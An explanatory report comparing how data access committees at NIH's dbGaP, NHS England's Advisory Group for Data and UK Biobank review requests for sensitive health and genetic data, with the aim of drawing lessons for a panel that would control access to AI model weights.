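# Independent data access committees in health and genomics research, and what they offer a panel for AI model weights

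## What a data access committee does

A data access committee reviews researchers' requests to use sensitive data, and either decides those requests or advises the organisation that does. Medical and genetic research relies on such committees because one team may spend years collecting records that many others could use, but the people in those records agreed to only some uses. In *Data Access Committees*, Cheah and Piasecki (2020) present the committee as a way to gain the benefits of sharing data with less of the harm that open publication could cause. The committee is part of a system called controlled access, in which the data holder (the organisation that has the data and is legally responsible for them) releases the data only to named, approved applicants, for a stated purpose and under a signed agreement.

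Three large data holders work this way. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, holds patient records. UK Biobank, a charity, holds health, lifestyle and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, runs the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), through which researchers apply for genetic data from many studies. Their committees differ a good deal, but requests follow a similar path at all three.

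### One request, from proposal to closure

Suppose a university cardiologist wants genetic data on people with heart failure and finds a suitable dataset in dbGaP. NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* requires the applicant to be a permanent employee of the university, at the level of a professor or senior researcher. Graduate students and postdoctoral fellows cannot apply, though they may work on the data under someone who can. The cardiologist writes a research use statement of one or two paragraphs describing what the project will do, and adds a summary for non-specialists.

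Before any NIH committee reads the request, a signing official at the applicant's university must approve and co-sign it. This official is an administrator who can legally bind the university. Under the NIH terms, the signature makes the university a party to the agreement, and the university certifies that the cardiologist is under no known sanctions. UK Biobank similarly requires that whoever signs for an institution be someone other than the lead researcher there.

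Staff then screen the request. At NHS England, a case officer looks at the legal basis for access, the security of the applicant's systems, whether NHS England can supply the data, and how the project would benefit health and social care, according to its *Data Access Request Service (DARS)*. Incomplete applications go back to the applicant. Applicants proposing a new or contentious use can get advice before they formally apply, according to NHS England's *I want to make an application to access data*. Only some applications go on to the outside advisers, the Advisory Group for Data.

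The cardiologist's request goes to a committee because every dbGaP dataset has one assigned to it. The committee can approve the request, reject it or return it for revision. If it rejects the request, it gives a reason, and the applicant may make changes and try again. The common reasons on NIH's list are that the letter of ethics approval doesn't meet the dataset's requirements, the research use statement proposes uses that participants didn't allow, or the form names the wrong people (some applicants name themselves as their own signing official).

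Approval brings the agreement into force. The cardiologist has promised NIH to use the data only for the project described, not to try to identify or contact participants, not to sell the data, and not to share them with anyone outside the approved request without written permission. NIH must be told of any breach within 24 hours of its discovery and receive a detailed written report within three business days after that. NHS England and UK Biobank issue their agreements after approval and give access only once both sides have signed.

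Access takes different forms. A dbGaP user can download files. NHS England either sends files by secure transfer or provides access through a secure data environment, a computing platform where approved researchers analyse data without taking them away. UK Biobank provides access on its own online platform.

The cardiologist has access to the data for one year. To renew, they must apply and report what they did with the data, what they published and whether anyone broke the terms. UK Biobank gives three years per application, according to its *Submitting an Application*. NHS England requires an annual compliance report for any agreement that runs for more than a year, and auditors check whether recipients are keeping to their contracts, according to its *Information for customers with a Data Sharing Agreement (DSA)*.

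When the project ends, the cardiologist must destroy every copy of the data and everything derived from them, on local machines and in the cloud. The NIH terms let the university keep encrypted copies of the minimum it needs to support published results or meet retention rules. NHS England asks recipients of files to complete a certificate of destruction, but unless an auditor checks, the data holder has little evidence beyond the recipient's own statement. Users of NHS England's secure data environment have nothing to delete because the data never left it.

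### Why data without names need control

All of this applies to data that no longer contains names. UK Biobank calls its data "de-identified", meaning that researchers receive no names, addresses, exact dates of birth or NHS numbers. They still receive a long record of each person's diagnoses, measurements and genes, which can be distinctive. Re-identification means matching such a record to a known individual, usually using information from another source.

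A few personal details can be enough to identify someone in de-identified health data. In March 2026, The Guardian reported that researchers had exposed UK Biobank data online dozens of times, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. One file held hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 participants. A reporter identified one volunteer's hospital records using the month and year of birth and details of one major operation that the volunteer had provided. UK Biobank replied that the possibility of identification can never be completely removed, but that identifying someone takes specific, matching information about them from another source.

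Researchers disagree about how serious the risk to individuals is. Rocher and Morley (2026), in *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, argue that individuals are often vulnerable and that the charity has played down the exposure. Slobogin, Tellis and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of research on genetic privacy*, summarise more than 60 articles from a research centre at Vanderbilt University and conclude that the risk is real but often overstated. One of those articles modelled an intruder who already knows that a particular person is among the 329,084 participants in a US research programme. Even for people near the top of the risk range, the expected risk stayed below the threshold that US agencies use, but it was higher for some racial, ethnic and gender groups. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a 2025 article, cites a review that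 found only six publicised attacks on health data, one of which involved data that met an existing standard for de-identification. That attack succeeded for about one record in 7,700 (a rate of 0.00013).

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because one in 7,700 is an average over a dataset, while the Guardian's test targeted one person about whom the searcher already knew two or three facts, as a relative, employer or former spouse would. The risk also depends on what the dataset contains. Murtagh, Blell and colleagues studied METADAC, a committee that controls access to data from five long-running British studies. Their paper, *Better governance, better access* (2018), notes that identification gets easier when an analysis combines details such as a narrowly defined place of residence, a minority ethnicity and a rare disease. METADAC's studies therefore release low-risk survey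 answers under an online licence, but the full committee must review any request that links survey answers to genetic data.

There are also reasons to control access besides the risk of re-identification. Cheah and Piasecki point out that research can stigmatise a whole community, defined by geography, disease or ethnicity, even if no member is identified. Participants also consented to certain uses of their data, and removing their names does not widen that consent.

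### Four questions

Committees go about their work in different ways, but most of what they and their staff check falls under four questions.

*Is the applicant genuine?* UK Biobank asks for a CV or institutional profile, up to five publications, details of any complaints in the past three years and a recent certificate in data protection. Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2024) surveyed 35 committee members around the world for *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, and about a third named checking a researcher's identity and credentials as a common cause of delay.

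*Is the purpose allowed?* For dbGaP, the applicant's research use statement must fit the dataset's data use limitations, which follow from what participants consented to. These limitations may allow any health research, for instance, or only work on one disease. UK Biobank's test is broader. Its *Completing your data access application form* requires applicants to explain how their research is "health-related" and "in the public interest".

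Cheah and Piasecki think a committee's main question should be whether the benefit of reusing the data is worth the risk. They say it should approve a request if the reuse has even minimal social value and the risk to participants and their communities is minimal. Repeating an earlier analysis to see whether it holds up would qualify. Murtagh and colleagues' criteria also include the danger of bringing a long-running study into disrepute, which could lead participants to withdraw. NIH reserves the right to refuse projects that could harm participants, the groups they belong to or the national security of the United States.

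The committee or its staff assess whether the safeguards are adequate by looking at where the data will be stored and who can access them. NIH asks applicants to name an IT director at their institution who can vouch for its systems.

Committees differ in which questions they ask. The dbGaP committees concentrate on the purpose of the request and whether it fits the consent participants gave, whereas NHS England's case officers also examine security and expected benefit. A committee that leaves a question out may be relying on someone else to answer it, such as the applicant's university or an ethics committee.

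The Five Safes, a framework from the UK's Office for National Statistics, includes many of the same considerations. In the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Regulatory guidance* (2018), safe projects are appropriate, ethical and of public benefit; safe people have the skills and training to handle the data; safe data have had identifying items removed; safe settings protect the data during use; and safe outputs are results that cannot identify anyone. The website *The Five Safes* stresses that a data holder must consider all five together, so a more tightly controlled setting might justify using more detailed data.

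### Ethics committees and access committees

Data access review is separate from ethics review. A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, examines a new study before it begins to check that participants will be properly informed and that the risks to them are reasonable. A data access committee usually acts later, when the data exist and someone else wants to use them, perhaps only for teaching or to check a published result. A project may need both reviews. For some dbGaP datasets, NIH requires approval from the applicant's local ethics committee before it grants access.

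Cheah and Piasecki argue that access committees should not copy ethics committees. Ethics review grew out of scandals in which researchers harmed their subjects, and it puts the burden of proof on the researcher. Reusing data exposes nobody to a new drug or an extra blood test, so in their view an access committee should treat applicants as potential collaborators, promote sharing, and leave the study's methods and statistics to others. The argument has limits, some of which they state. It draws on their experience with one committee, at a tropical medicine unit in Thailand, and it does not extend to records from routine care, which are most of what NHS England holds. In practice, Murtagh and colleagues report, some access committees judge the scientific quality of every application, and nearly all do so when the request is for material that can be used up, such as blood samples.

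### Advice, decisions and what to compare

Some data access committees advise the data holder, which may decline to follow the advice, while others approve or refuse requests themselves. NHS England's Advisory Group for Data is advisory, and the NIH committees decide. Outsiders can easily miss the difference when a data holder nearly always follows the advice, because the holder acts differently from one bound by the advice only when it disagrees with the committee.

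Committees also differ in size and expertise. In the survey by Lawson and colleagues, nearly half of those who gave a figure sat on committees of five to ten members, and about a third on committees of two to four. Majority voting and unanimity were equally common. These results are rough indications because the survey had 35 respondents, some of them recruited from a working group on committee standards.

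A lay member brings the view of patients, participants or the public and does not sit as a professional expert. An independent member is someone the data holder does not employ, so a professor from another university may be independent without being lay.

Independence matters because the people who collected the data may have reasons not to share them. Shabani, Dyke and colleagues (2015) warn in *Controlled Access under Review* that such conflicts of interest can distort review when data producers help run the committee. By contrast, Cheah and Piasecki argue that institutions share more willingly if they keep the final say, and that it is unclear who an independent committee answers to.

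Decision records are the minutes, approval statistics or project registers that a committee or data holder publishes about its decisions. NHS England puts details of each agreement in a public register, and NIH posts the name of each approved researcher with their research use statement. Such registers list only approvals, so a reader cannot learn from them what the committee turned down, or why.

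### Model weights, and four views of who should judge

A similar committee could examine requests for AI model weights, which are not personal data. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and alter it. The developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, often keeps the weights to itself and lets outsiders use the model only through its own servers, where they can type in questions and read the answers. Some researchers need the weights so that they can record the model's internal activity as it produces an answer and look for signs of faults that the answer does not reveal. With the weights, they can also retrain the model, for example to find out how easily someone could remove its safety training. A careless or malicious holder could use the same copy to remove that training for actual use rather than as a test.

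There are at least four views on how to control access to sensitive material. In NHS England's arrangement, independent advisers examine requests and the data holder decides them. At UK Biobank, a committee of the data holder's own board decides. In the NIH model, government staff decide, checking each request against what participants consented to. A fourth view is that control after approval matters more than the committee. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), writing in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* after UK Biobank data appeared for sale in China (UK Biobank, 2026), argue that oversight should last as long as the data are in use, with prior review as one part of it.

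## NHS England: independent advisers who examine requests but do not decide them

NHS England sends its harder requests for patient data to the Advisory Group for Data (AGD), but it does not have to follow the group's advice. The best case for this arrangement comes from AGD's chair, Jon Fistein, whose background is in medicine, law and information governance, in *A new chapter for the Advisory Group for Data* (June 2026). Fistein argues that a clinician, a statistician, an ethicist and a person whose own records are in the dataset will each notice different things about a request, and that discussing it together produces better advice than any single discipline could.

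Good advice from AGD on one hard question can also settle many later ones, because NHS England draws on it when writing the precedents and standards that staff apply to routine requests. Fistein counts it as a success when advice helps a useful project go ahead, as well as when it stops one that should not. She calls AGD "an external check that keeps the system honest with itself". NHS England has to keep earning the public's confidence, so it needs independent people whose advice others can read and check.

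The group does not need to make the final decision to do any of this. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS England's protection of patient data* (2023), the statutory guidance that shapes AGD, leaves NHS England's board ultimately responsible for meeting the organisation's legal duties. If outsiders decided requests, NHS England would bear the legal consequences of their decisions. The drawback of leaving the decision with NHS England is that the advisers can help only if staff consult them at the right time and then act on their advice.

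### From IGARD to AGD

AGD had two predecessors. The first, the Data Access Advisory Group, advised NHS Digital, the national body that then collected and released England's health data. It advised only on Hospital Episode Statistics (records of hospital care) and one mental health dataset. In February 2017 NHS Digital replaced it with the Independent Group Advising on the Release of Data (IGARD), which covered all the data NHS Digital released, as UKAuthority reported in *New group to oversee NHS Digital data releases* (2017). HTN listed IGARD's first members as an independent chair, six specialists and three lay members. Three of the specialists came from the old group, and Fistein was another of the six. Kirsty Irvine, one of the lay members, later chaired both IGARD and AGD.

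On 1 February 2023 the government abolished NHS Digital and moved its functions to NHS England, which replaced IGARD with the Advisory Group for Data (AGD). The outside advisers hardly changed at first. All seven who attended AGD's meeting on 9 February had been at IGARD's meeting two weeks earlier (Advisory Group for Data, 2023).

NHS Digital, the previous data holder, mainly ran systems and supplied data to others, whereas NHS England plans and pays for health services and so has its own uses for the records it now holds. Critics in Parliament worried that it would guard them less carefully. In response, the Department's guidance gives the group a say over NHS England's own access as well as outsiders'. When NHS England's analysts request identifiable data for planning or research, the review should be as rigorous as the one an outside university faces.

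AGD has a weaker legal position than the Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG), which the Health Research Authority appoints. Under the guidance, NHS England should have a data advisory group and seek its advice. NHS England must "have regard to" that guidance, which means it has to take the guidance into account but can depart from it for good reason. The Authority's *CAG advice to NHS England* explains that NHS England must by law have regard to CAG's advice itself. In that role, CAG advises on general issues about the release of data, not on individual cases. It also advises on section 251 support, a separate legal permission that lets researchers use confidential patient information without consent. Many of the requests that reach AGD depend on that permission.

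### Who sits on the group

AGD has specialist members, lay members and NHS England staff members. NHS England's *Roles and responsibilities of Advisory Group for Data (AGD) members* defines a lay member as someone with experience as a patient, research participant, unpaid carer or service user, or with knowledge of public engagement and advocacy. The last criterion is broad enough to include people whose job is patient involvement. Independent members bring their own expertise and do not represent an employer or a profession.

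The table compares the IGARD members who met on 26 January 2023, days before NHS Digital ended, with AGD's membership in June 2026. The IGARD column comes from IGARD's *Minutes of meeting held via videoconference 26 January 2023* (2023).

| Role | IGARD, January 2023 | AGD, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent chair | 1 | 1 |
| Lay members | 2 | 2 |
| GPs | 3 | 1 |
| Other clinicians | 0 | 1 |
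| Ethics specialist | 1 | 1 |
| Academics and statisticians | 2 | 2 |
| Information governance specialist | 0 | 1 |
| Offices of the data holder with a member | 0 | 3 |

AGD has the same number of outsiders as IGARD had. The big difference, shown in the last row, is that AGD also has members who represent three senior officers of NHS England. NHS Digital's staff attended IGARD meetings to present applications, but they were not members. The Caldicott Guardian is responsible for protecting the confidentiality of patients' information. The data protection officer monitors whether the organisation complies with data protection law. The chief data and analytics officer leads the part of NHS England that analyses data and handles data requests.

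The data and analytics seat makes AGD less external than Fistein's phrase suggests. Its holder, Michael Chapman, was director of data access and partnerships when the group met in February 2024 (Advisory Group for Data, 2024), and the staff who prepare applications work in that department. Chapman or a delegate therefore helps to form the group's advice on his own department's cases. The Department's guidance requires such a member, and the group needs somebody who knows what the datasets contain and what staff can realistically check.

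A valid meeting needs at least five members, including three independent members and two of the three from NHS England, according to the terms of reference quoted by the Advisory Group for Data (2025). Even the smallest valid meeting therefore has an independent majority, as the guidance requires, but the independent members cannot hold a valid meeting without NHS England members.

AGD answers to NHS England's senior information risk owner (SIRO), the executive director accountable for all of the organisation's information risk. A representative of the SIRO must attend every AGD meeting but is not a member.

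Independent members get their places through open public recruitment. The group meets on most Thursdays, usually online. In February 2025 NHS England's *Independent Chair* advertised the top post at £39,920 for a minimum of 80 days' work a year, or about £499 a day. The chair must not hold any other job at NHS England, but is employed by it "for tax reasons". NHS England therefore pays the people who scrutinise it and sets their rate. In February 2024 the advisers learned that NHS England's human resources department had turned down a request for a further 10% rise in a day rate that dated from 2016.

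Members declare their interests at the start of each meeting, and the group decides whether any of them is a conflict. The group is fairly tolerant of personal interests. In June 2025 several members noted that a proposed study of careers in the NHS would include their own records, and all of them took part in the discussion.

### An AI study from Oxford

The University of Oxford asked to amend its data sharing agreement with NHS England for DART, a study that uses AI to analyse data on patients with chest diseases. The amendment was partly to cover many more patients. When the Advisory Group for Data (2026) considered the request on 11 June 2026, Fistein declared a professional link to the university and a professional and personal relationship with one of the co-investigators, but no specific connection with the application. The group agreed that none of this was a conflict of interest.

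NHS England asked for advice on whether Oxford had justified the larger number of patients, whether the right organisations were taking legal responsibility for the data, whether the project met NHS England's standard on commercial purposes, and whether Oxford had informed and consulted patients well enough, given public interest in AI.

On the first, the advisers had too little detail to form a firm view, though the number of patients looked disproportionately large to them. Oxford argued that including more patients would reduce bias in the algorithm. The advisers called this an over-simplification, and they had a point, because a bigger sample that leaves out the same kinds of people will be biased in the same way. They wanted Oxford to explain how it would deal with bias and give specific examples of how the extra data would affect the model's training.

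The second point was whether the companies involved were data controllers or data processors. A data controller decides why and how to use personal data and carries the main legal duties, while a data processor only acts on a controller's instructions. Oxford named itself as the sole controller in its application and treated the companies as processors. The advisers thought that two of them, Optellum and GE Healthcare, appeared to be making a controller's decisions, because they were training and deploying the tool that the patients' data would help to build. They advised NHS England to raise this with Oxford.

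They also concluded that the application did not meet the commercial standard and that Oxford needed to do more work on the balance between public and commercial benefit and on who would own the resulting intellectual property. Oxford had consulted some patients, but the advisers could not tell whether the consultation covered the whole programme or only this part of it. They wanted evidence of what patients thought about the companies' role, the ownership of any invention and the use of AI.

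The advisers also raised an issue that NHS England had not asked about. Parts of the application suggested that Oxford might already be developing an AI algorithm with the data, which would breach its existing agreement, but other parts described this as a future plan. The advisers told NHS England to find out urgently which was true. They also asked where Oxford would store the data and who would have access.

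The group advised against any further release until NHS England had dealt with these points. This case supports Fistein's argument about mixed expertise. The objections drew on statistics, data protection law and a sense of what patients would expect, and the most serious one came from advisers who read carefully and were free to go beyond the questions put to them.

Advice against a release is often provisional. At the same meeting, the group advised against releasing data for a University of Manchester study of childhood arthritis, but it welcomed the study and encouraged the release once Manchester had resolved the problems. One of these was the legal basis for using records of children under 16. A year earlier, the group had declined to support a study of deaths among former professional footballers, but suggested that the researchers send their list of players to NHS England, which would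 try to match it to health records and report only statistics on how well the matching had worked. The researchers would then know if the matches were poor before any player's medical details were released.

### What NHS England does with the advice

The day after each meeting, data access staff go through the results with the SIRO's representative. They then raise the group's points with the applicant and judge whether the answers are good enough. The group doesn't automatically see the request again.

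AGD has wanted to know what happens at this stage since its early days, and its members now check a sample of cases about once a month. For the June 2026 check, they looked at six requests they had advised on between January and March. Most of the files clearly showed how staff had dealt with the group's comments, but a few did not.

The worst case was an application from Cardiff University. The group had supported it in February on condition that Cardiff and NHS England addressed certain comments. When members read the file in June, one comment appeared to have had no response. On another, the information given to the group in February had apparently been wrong, so its advice on that point was invalid and the application should have come back to the group. Members thought the case serious enough to raise with the SIRO's representative before the meeting, and NHS England agreed to report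 back on it. Members also asked managers to make sure that data access staff "feel empowered" to return to the group when its advice is unclear or based on a mistake, which suggests that some staff did not feel able to do so.

Part of the trouble was that NHS England's case management system did not always display the documents, so neither the reviewers nor the staff could reliably trace how a decision was made. Fistein presents auditable advice as one of the foundations of public trust, but on this evidence the advice is easier to audit than what NHS England does in response. Six cases are too few to give a failure rate, but they show that a data holder can depart from advice without deciding to, because a busy team closes a file before resolving every point.

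The group sometimes sees a request only after the SIRO has approved it. At the June 2026 meeting it also heard about three changes that the SIRO had approved in March. One let the Department for Transport see identifiable postcodes in a study of pre-hospital emergency care. Another revived an agreement that had expired in August 2024. The third concerned a research team that had not certified within a year, as required, that it had destroyed some of its data. The group supported all three. Discussing them may have been a sensible use of its time, since it had reviewed earlier versions of each project, but its support could not have made much difference three months after approval.

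Members sometimes disagree, and the guidance requires the minutes to record a dissent if the member asks. Two of the six cases in the June sample had gone forward despite the objection of one independent member. In one of these, which concerned the University of Bristol, the dissenter doubted that the plans did enough to protect the confidentiality of people's non-health data.

### Precedents and the requests that AGD never sees

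AGD could not discuss every request, and the Department did not intend it to. Under the guidance, the full group should generally advise on requests that NHS England considers complex, novel or contentious, particularly where no precedent covers them. A precedent is an agreed class of request that staff may approve without sending each case to the group. The group advises on what the precedents should be, and the Department expected it to review fewer individual requests as it agreed more precedents.

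On 1 February 2024, the advisers discussed a system that NHS England had built to pick out groups of patients who needed particular care, starting with COVID vaccination. They were highly confident in how staff had thought through the risks, so they suggested that NHS England bring future uses back to them only if those uses were novel or contentious, and NHS England agreed.

Later that day they considered an Oxford drug trial whose researchers wanted more data on participants, some of whom had joined around 2010. Staff had noted that the case might inform future precedents. The advisers objected because whether participants would be surprised by the longer follow-up depended on a subjective reading of what they had signed, and another trial's paperwork might need a different answer. They supported the extra use for people who had since gone through a follow-up process with the study team,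 but not for those who had heard nothing since they joined. Precedents work well when the relevant facts are the same each time, so they are poorly suited to judging old consent, where the wording and the people involved differ between trials.

Staff could stretch a precedent to fit a case it was never meant for. To guard against this, the Advisory Group for Data (AGD) samples requests that staff approved under precedents and that no independent person had reviewed in the past six months, or ever. At its meeting of 18 June, AGD discussed figures from this work, and members suggested narrowing each check to a specific point and having reviewers work in pairs (Advisory Group for Data, 2026).

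The rules for sorting easy requests from hard ones took much longer to settle than planned. The guidance refers to "a clearly understood risk management framework", but in February 2024 the advisers told NHS England that they knew of no such framework. Lord Hunt had raised the same gap in the House of Lords the previous June. NHS England replied that they should use its existing standards and precedents. In June 2025 the group was still working under that interim arrangement, in place since February 2023, and formally asked for a timetable.

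A broad agreement can also let individual projects go ahead without AGD reviewing them. Foresight, an AI project that used patient data inside NHS England's secure data environment, ran under an existing agreement with a COVID research consortium, which reviewed projects itself. In 2025 the Joint GP IT Committee, a separate body that represents family doctors on IT matters, objected to the inclusion of GP data and asked NHS England to pause the project. NHS England did so, and its data protection office began a review. NHS England also barred new projects under the agreement and promised to bring the last ones already in the queue to AGD for advice. AGD could comment on Foresight by then, but it was the committee's objection that led to the pause.

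### The dispute over the terms of reference

For its first 14 months AGD had no agreed rules. Its meetings opened with the SIRO's representative proposing that Irvine chair, that NHS England publish the minutes, and that NHS England's own representatives join the discussion without being part of any consensus. If nobody objected, the meeting went ahead. The Department's guidance of May 2023 required proper terms of reference. NHS England's board or one of its sub-committees had to agree them after consulting the Department and the National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on the use of health data.

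The draft went to NHS England's Data, Digital and Technology Committee on 12 July 2023. The committee concluded that AGD should be audited to check that it was acting proportionately and was not "unnecessarily disruptive to delivery and transformation". The wording became public through a House of Lords question, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*. The questioner asked how the committee's conclusion was consistent with a minister's assurance, given a week before NHS Digital closed, that the merger would not weaken the protection of data.

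The committee's worry has some basis. An advisory group cannot veto a project, but it can delay one by making it wait for a meeting, answer 14 comments and come back again. By June 2025 Our Future Health, a large programme that recruits volunteers for medical research, had been to AGD 12 times and to IGARD four times before that. Still, the committee's wording implied that AGD should be judged by delivery, whereas the government had presented it as central to keeping protections as strong as they were under NHS Digital.

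On 11 January 2024 the advisers complained that nobody had told them the draft was going to the committee or passed on the committee's feedback, and that the committee's minutes suggested a possible misunderstanding of their advisory role. Asked about these complaints, the government said in a reply published on Parallel Parliament that the Department had not discussed the July meeting with NHS England. It referred to the guidance for AGD's role and left the rest to NHS England. In answer to the earlier question, it had declined to set any criteria for judging the group beyond those in the guidance.

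Three weeks later the advisers noted that more than eight months had passed since the guidance came out. They asked again for a record of which drafts had gone to whom and when. At the meeting, NHS England's director of privacy and information governance promised to show them the next version before it went to the board. They also heard that the accountancy firm Deloitte would soon audit how NHS England keeps data safe, and that the audit might include the process for AGD. NHS England sent the chair a new draft on 5 February, and the terms took effect on 1 April 2024.

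Making NHS England's representatives full members mattered more than the delay. During the interim period, they had stood outside the consensus. The change followed the guidance, and the outside members kept their majority. But under IGARD and AGD's interim rules, the advice had come only from outside members. AGD's collective view now includes the views of NHS England employees, and readers of its advice cannot always tell the two groups' views apart.

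The episode also showed that an advisory group can do little about its own position. Its members could ask questions and put their complaints in published minutes, which in this case someone in Parliament read. They could not approve their own rules or make NHS England act faster. In March 2025 they sent NHS England a review of the terms, and in June they had to ask whether anyone had considered it. They were revising the terms again in June 2026.

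### The transfer to the Department

AGD will soon have another change of data holder. The government is merging NHS England into the Department of Health and Social Care, and Fistein expects NHS England's responsibilities for data to pass to the Department and AGD to keep working through the transition. The transfer had not happened by the end of June 2026, but NHS England was already cutting staff. At the meeting on 18 June, members discussed how the cuts and the merger might affect their work.

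Fistein argues that independent challenge matters more in such a period, when patients need confidence in how their data is handled, whichever organisation is responsible. At present the Secretary of State issues guidance that NHS England must take into account, and NHS England must consult the Department before it changes AGD's terms of reference. If the Department holds the data itself after the merger, the same minister will be responsible for both the guidance and the body that must take it into account, unless new legislation gives one of those jobs to somebody else. The 2023 guidance is also addressed to NHS England by name, so AGD will need a new basis for its existence, which took 14 months to arrange last time.

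## UK Biobank: a committee of the data holder's own board

At UK Biobank, a committee of the organisation's own board sets the access rules and decides difficult requests, and staff approve the rest. UK Biobank has no outside group like AGD. The best case for this arrangement draws on *The advantages of UK Biobank's open‐access strategy for health research* (Conroy, Sellors and colleagues, 2019). In this review, nine members of UK Biobank's scientific and management teams argue that a large health study does most good when researchers anywhere can use it quickly and on the same terms.

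The case starts from consent. UK Biobank's volunteers agreed that academic and commercial researchers, in Britain and abroad, could use their data for health-related research in the public interest. An outside panel that turned away companies or foreign universities would narrow the permission volunteers had already given. NHS patients, by contrast, did not sign up for research when they saw a doctor, which is partly why AGD spends so much time on legal permissions and on what patients would expect.

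Staff also know things about the collection that an outsider reading one request at a time could miss. UK Biobank at first expected researchers to test blood from a few thousand people who had developed a disease and a similar number who had not. Each of these studies might have looked reasonable by itself, but staff came to see that results from many separate batches would be hard to compare across all participants, and that retrieving samples repeatedly would cost more and use up more blood. UK Biobank now considers sample requests only if the researchers will test all participants, or a large share of them, and others can use the results.

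The time from application to data release at UK Biobank fell from 69 weeks in 2013 to 24 weeks by the end of 2018. All applicants face the same criteria and sign the same contract, which UK Biobank will not negotiate. By 2019 researchers had submitted more than 1,500 applications, about two-thirds of them from outside the UK, and had published more than 600 papers. Companies also paid for work that public funders could rarely afford. The drug company Regeneron and its partners were sequencing the protein-coding genes of all 500,000 participants, and other researchers would get the results after a limited period of exclusive use.

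This record is good evidence for wide access but weaker evidence that the data holder should decide who gets it, because an independent committee could apply an equally generous policy. Simpler forms and staff approval of routine requests helped cut the waiting time, and NHS England's precedents also let staff approve routine requests while independent advisers consider the rest. The data holder's knowledge of the collection is a stronger argument for letting it decide where samples can run out, though staff could share that knowledge with an independent committee.

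### What staff decide and what the committee decides

Researchers register and apply through UK Biobank's online Access Management System. The Access Team first checks the researcher's identity and that they work for the institution they name. Under the *Access Procedures* (2022), the team aims to finish this within five days. In-house scientists then judge whether the project is health-related research in the public interest. According to *Apply for access*, the findings should be likely to benefit people's health and should not cause harm, for example by perpetuating stereotypes about a group. The scientists leave the quality of the research to the applicant unless the proposal looks "untenable, absurd or unethical".

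The scientists can approve a request for data themselves if they are satisfied with it. The Access Committee, which meets quarterly, sees the approval in a list "for information only", though its members may raise questions. The scientists can also return a request for changes, but they must refer it to the committee if they want to refuse it or if it is novel or contentious.

Staff can therefore approve applications themselves, but only the committee can reject them. This protects researchers from over-cautious staff. Participants have less protection from hasty approvals, because UK Biobank can release data without the committee reading the application first.

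UK Biobank gave staff this power because it regarded most data-only requests as uncontentious. Conroy and colleagues report that it approved 99% of them. That could mean that applicants rarely propose anything improper, or that the test is easy to pass. It's not possible to tell which from this figure, partly because it leaves out people who changed their plans or gave up after a first response from staff. A 1% refusal rate on some 1,500 applications would mean about 15 refusals. By March 2025 UK Biobank had approved more than 4,500 applications and said it had rejected "many others", without giving a number.

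UK Biobank was slow to update its public description of the process. Its web page *Access Committee*, still online in July 2025, described the process used when access began, in which the charity's Principal Investigator made a recommendation on each application and the committee confirmed it. A participant who read the page could reasonably have thought that every project still needed the committee's approval.

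Staff also depend on what applicants tell them. medConfidential, which campaigns for medical privacy, reports in *Annex 4B* (2026) that the public version of the application form shrank from three and a half pages to one in 2025. In one item, applicants answer "Yes" or "Not Sure" to confirm whether they intend to do health-related research. NHS England's applications can run to tens of pages. medConfidential is right that reviewers cannot weigh information that nobody has requested, although length is a poor measure of scrutiny and UK Biobank does tell applicants in its guidance to explain the public interest in their work.

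The committee itself decides all requests for biological samples and all requests to contact participants, which made up about 4% and 1% of applications in 2019. Samples can be used up, and participants can tire of being contacted. Inviting only people with a particular genetic variant to join a study would also accidentally reveal information about their genes to them, although they joined UK Biobank on the understanding that they would not receive results.

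Applicants facing refusal have three months to ask UK Biobank to reconsider. The Access Committee or the full board hears the case, and the procedures provide no appeal to anyone outside the charity.

### Who sits on the committee

In June 2026 Professor Sir Michael Ferguson, a life scientist at the University of Dundee, chaired the committee. UK Biobank listed five other members, from the University of Exeter, the University of Pennsylvania, Imperial College London, the Wellcome Sanger Institute and the Institute of Translational Genomics. The list included no lay member. Professor Michael Parker of the Ethox Centre, a bioethics centre at the University of Oxford, advises the committee on ethics. Ferguson is also a governor of Wellcome, one of UK Biobank's two core funders. Both funders wanted wide access from the start.

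UK Biobank's terms of reference (2025) provide for a committee of at least two of the charity's directors and up to four external members. The document does not name the committee, but it assigns the duties set out in the Access Procedures, so this is almost certainly the Access Committee. The board appoints the members and the chair. The quorum is two members, neither of whom has to be external, so two directors alone could approve a contentious project. AGD's quorum is five members, three of them independent.

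UK Biobank's directors have overall responsibility for directing and managing the organisation, so they have its interests to look after when they judge a request. They would count as independent members only on a narrow definition, under which it is enough that a charity's directors are not usually its employees.

Under the 2022 procedures, the committee must refer any application on which it is not unanimous to the full board. A single member can therefore force a referral by objecting, whereas a dissenter on AGD can only have the objection minuted. UK Biobank's rule on conflicts of interest is stricter than AGD's. UK Biobank (2025) requires members to leave the meeting while the committee discusses an application from their own institution. AGD judges each link case by case, and it saw no conflict in Fistein's connection with Oxford. But UK Biobank's rule matters only for the small share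 of applications that reach a meeting.

UK Biobank's *Access Procedures* (2011) originally required the committee to have three scientists from the board and a "non-scientist" chair, also from the board, with a background in law or ethics. An independent Ethics and Governance Council could follow each application through the process, comment at any time and report publicly on whether UK Biobank was keeping to its own rules, but it did not review applications itself. By 2022 UK Biobank had dropped the requirement for a non-scientist chair and replaced the council with an Ethics Advisory Committee, a sub-committee of the board.

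### What the ethics and participant groups can do

The Ethics Advisory Committee advises the board on ethical issues in running and using the resource. Its chair is Nicola Perrin, who heads the Association of Medical Research Charities, and UK Biobank lists academics from Cardiff, King's College London and Oxford among the members. Two UK Biobank participants, a solicitor and a nurse, also sit on the committee. They come from the Participant Advisory Group, whose job, according to UK Biobank, is to keep the charity informed of participants' views.

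Neither group can approve, refuse or halt a project. The Access Committee refers some applications to one or both of them for comment, and under the 2022 procedures a representative of the ethics committee attends the Access Committee's meetings. But if staff see nothing unusual in a request, they approve it without consulting either group. The groups have more influence over general policy, as the dispute over insurers later showed.

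Participants could have a larger part in access decisions. Our Future Health, the other volunteer research programme, has participants and members of the public on the board that approves its access requests (Our Future Health, *The Access Board*).
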